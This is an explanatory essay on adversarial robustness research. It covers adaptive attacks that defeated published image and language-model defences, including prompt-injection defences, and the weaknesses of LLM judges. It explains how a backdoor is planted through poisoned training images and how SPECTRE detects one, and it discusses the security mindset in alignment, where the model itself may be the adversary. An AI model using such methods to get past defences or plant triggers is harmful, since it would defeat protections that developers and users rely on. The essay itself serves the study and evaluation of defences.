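Suppose a developer protects a classifier by blurring every image slightly. The blur smooths away the fine patterns in existing adversarial examples, so the classifier labels them correctly again. But an attacker who knows about the blur can search for a coarser pattern that survives it, much as researchers used RP2 to find stickers that survive a printer and a camera. An excellent score on the existing examples is therefore little evidence that the defence works.

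Security researchers therefore assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. They assume this even though real attackers often know little, because a company can't change its defence every time a detail leaks, and an attacker who can keep trying will learn a good deal about it. An attack designed with the defence in mind is called an adaptive attack.

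Gilmer and colleagues explain that the difficulty of defence depends on whether the attacker or the developer moves first. If attackers commit to a method first, the developer can collect examples and train a model to recognise them. A developer who has to release a defence first faces a far harder task, because the defence must withstand every method that anyone later invents. Some papers did not specify which order they assumed. Their defences might have been useful against known attacks, but readers took them as protection against new ones.

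In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and got around seven of them. Many of the defences had made the model's gradients useless for finding an attack without removing the errors that an attack would exploit. The researchers replaced those gradients with approximations and found the errors again. This paper and two earlier ones by Carlini and Wagner showed that a total of 18 defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

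Readers can catch some bad evaluations without running an attack. Gilmer and colleagues suggest looking for what they call hardness inversion, where a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and more, so if a paper reports that its model resists the white-box attack better, the white-box attack probably got stuck, and the true robustness is lower than either figure.

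Some researchers now attack their own work. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) protects image models from attackers who repeatedly query a model and watch its scores. Its creators tested it against an attacker who expects misleading scores and sometimes accepts a step that seems to make things worse, to avoid getting trapped. The defence did worst against this attacker but still matched the best earlier method. Such a test is better than using only old attacks, but a test by somebody else is more convincing, because inventors have little incentive to think of an attack that would ruin their paper.

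### Whether models have become more robust

The same pattern appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The 2026 benchmark for web agents cites another group that defeated all eight prompt-injection defences it tried. In the benchmark, the attacker knows a defence's prompts and decision rules, but not the model's internal numbers, and has up to ten rounds to improve each attack.

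*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the same imbalance, in which the attacker learns from every failed attempt while the typical defence does not change after release. In its tests, two attacks that adapt in this way defeated both of the fixed defences. The paper proposes a defence that updates its own rules in response to the attacks it encounters. Evtimov and colleagues had called for adaptive defences in 2020. The newer idea will need the same hard tests, since an attacker may also learn how to influence what the defence learns.

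Progress on images has also been slow. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider even the artificial problem of small pixel changes largely unsolved after a decade of work. They expect less progress in the next decade because language models raise problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The difficulty of evaluation matters most here, because it limits what anyone can claim about progress. A road-sign classifier's label is either right or wrong, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually leave that decision to another language model. This judge may count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. It can also overrate a defence that filters answers in much the same way as it does. Such a defence blocks exactly the answers that the judge would have marked as harmful, so its score looks nearly perfect even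 if other kinds of harmful answers get through. A defence can also score well by refusing everything, so researchers have to measure how useful the model still is across an open-ended range of tasks.

Attacks on language models are harder to search for than attacks on image models. An image attack can follow the gradient, and automatic methods have long been better than people at finding one, so surviving a careful automatic attack was a meaningful test of a defence. Text consists of separate words, and changing one can alter the result unpredictably. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find the worst attacks by hand, so an automatic attack on a language model may fail only because the attack was poor. Companies also change their models without notice, so another group may be unable to repeat the test.

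Prompt injection is a partial exception. A tester can check whether an agent sent the forbidden email without relying on a judge. But the attacker may write anything, and researchers have no agreed limit comparable to 8/255 that would let them compare defences.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, but they distinguish typical attacks from the worst ones. A model that resists 99 casual attempts and fails on the hundredth has improved for most purposes, but not much against someone who can make a hundred attempts. Most models can still produce harmful answers for a determined attacker. On this evidence, robustness against ordinary attacks has probably improved, while robustness against strong adaptive attacks has improved little, if at all.

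Gilmer's group and Rando's group both ask researchers to state whether they are protecting a real system or studying how models work, though their recommendations seem opposed. Gilmer's group wanted security researchers to study realistic attackers instead of artificial games. Rando's group wants more work on narrow, formal problems, arguing that a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving vaguer ones. The pixel limit is a poor guide for protecting a real system but still a reasonable tool for studying how models work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives one reason to keep it. Tiny changes can reduce a model that outperforms people to random guessing, so the measure captures a difference between people and machines that ordinary accuracy misses.

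### Poisoned data and the statistical approach

Some UW research on robustness came from outside computer security. Sewoong Oh, also a professor in the Allen School, approaches it from statistics and machine learning. His work on poisoned data typically starts with a mathematical assumption rather than a particular product or attacker. For example, he may assume that an attacker controls at most a small fraction of the training examples and can change them in any way, and then study how much an algorithm can still learn reliably from the whole set.

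In *SPECTRE* (2021), Jonathan Hayase, Weihao Kong, Raghav Somani and Oh applied this approach to backdoors. To plant one, an attacker adds a few training images that carry a small mark and a wrong label. The finished model does well on ordinary images, so its developer notices nothing, but it gives the attacker's label to any image with the mark. The defence looks for the poisoned images before the final training:

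1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its internal representation h of each image, which is a list of numbers.
2. Estimate the centre μ and the spread Σ of the clean representations, using methods that a minority of bad examples can't distort much.
3. Rescale each representation to Σ<sup>−1/2</sup>(h − μ), so that clean images vary equally in every direction.
4. Remove the images that still stand out, and train again.

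The third step matters because clean images vary a lot in some directions, and that variation can hide the poisoned ones. After rescaling, a small but consistent difference becomes visible.

Researchers who start from statistics can sometimes prove what an algorithm tolerates, provided their assumptions hold. The security lab's experiments rarely allow proofs, but they can show that an assumption is false. SPECTRE depends on poisoned images looking different inside the network, and an attacker who knows this can try to make them look ordinary. When Roesner and Kohno studied poisoned benchmarks, they instead began by looking for what an outsider could tamper with.

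Language models make the statistical approach harder to apply. Rando and colleagues point out that developers train them in several stages, so an attacker can choose which stage to interfere with, and a later stage may overwrite what the attacker planted. A clean comparison would require retraining the model without the poison, which can cost millions of dollars for a leading model.

### The security mindset in AI alignment

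The phrase "security mindset" also spread further than the lab's experiments did. Nine years after Schneier's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied it to AI alignment in two essays written as dialogues, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (both 2017). He distinguished the mindset from worry about attacks. A worried designer imagines a thief stealing the password file and encrypts it, while a designer with the security mindset stores only values computed from the passwords, so that the system's safety rests on fewer assumptions. Yudkowsky argued that people who build very capable AI need this mindset, because a system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal will tend to find the cases its designers overlooked. Kohno had the more modest aim of teaching students to look for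 failures in other people's products.

The analogy depends on an opponent, which is how Kohno distinguishes security from reliability. In alignment, the opponent would be the model itself, and researchers disagree about whether training produces such a model. If it doesn't, many of the failures are accidents and ordinary testing helps a great deal, but if it does, one overlooked gap may be enough for the model to cause a failure.
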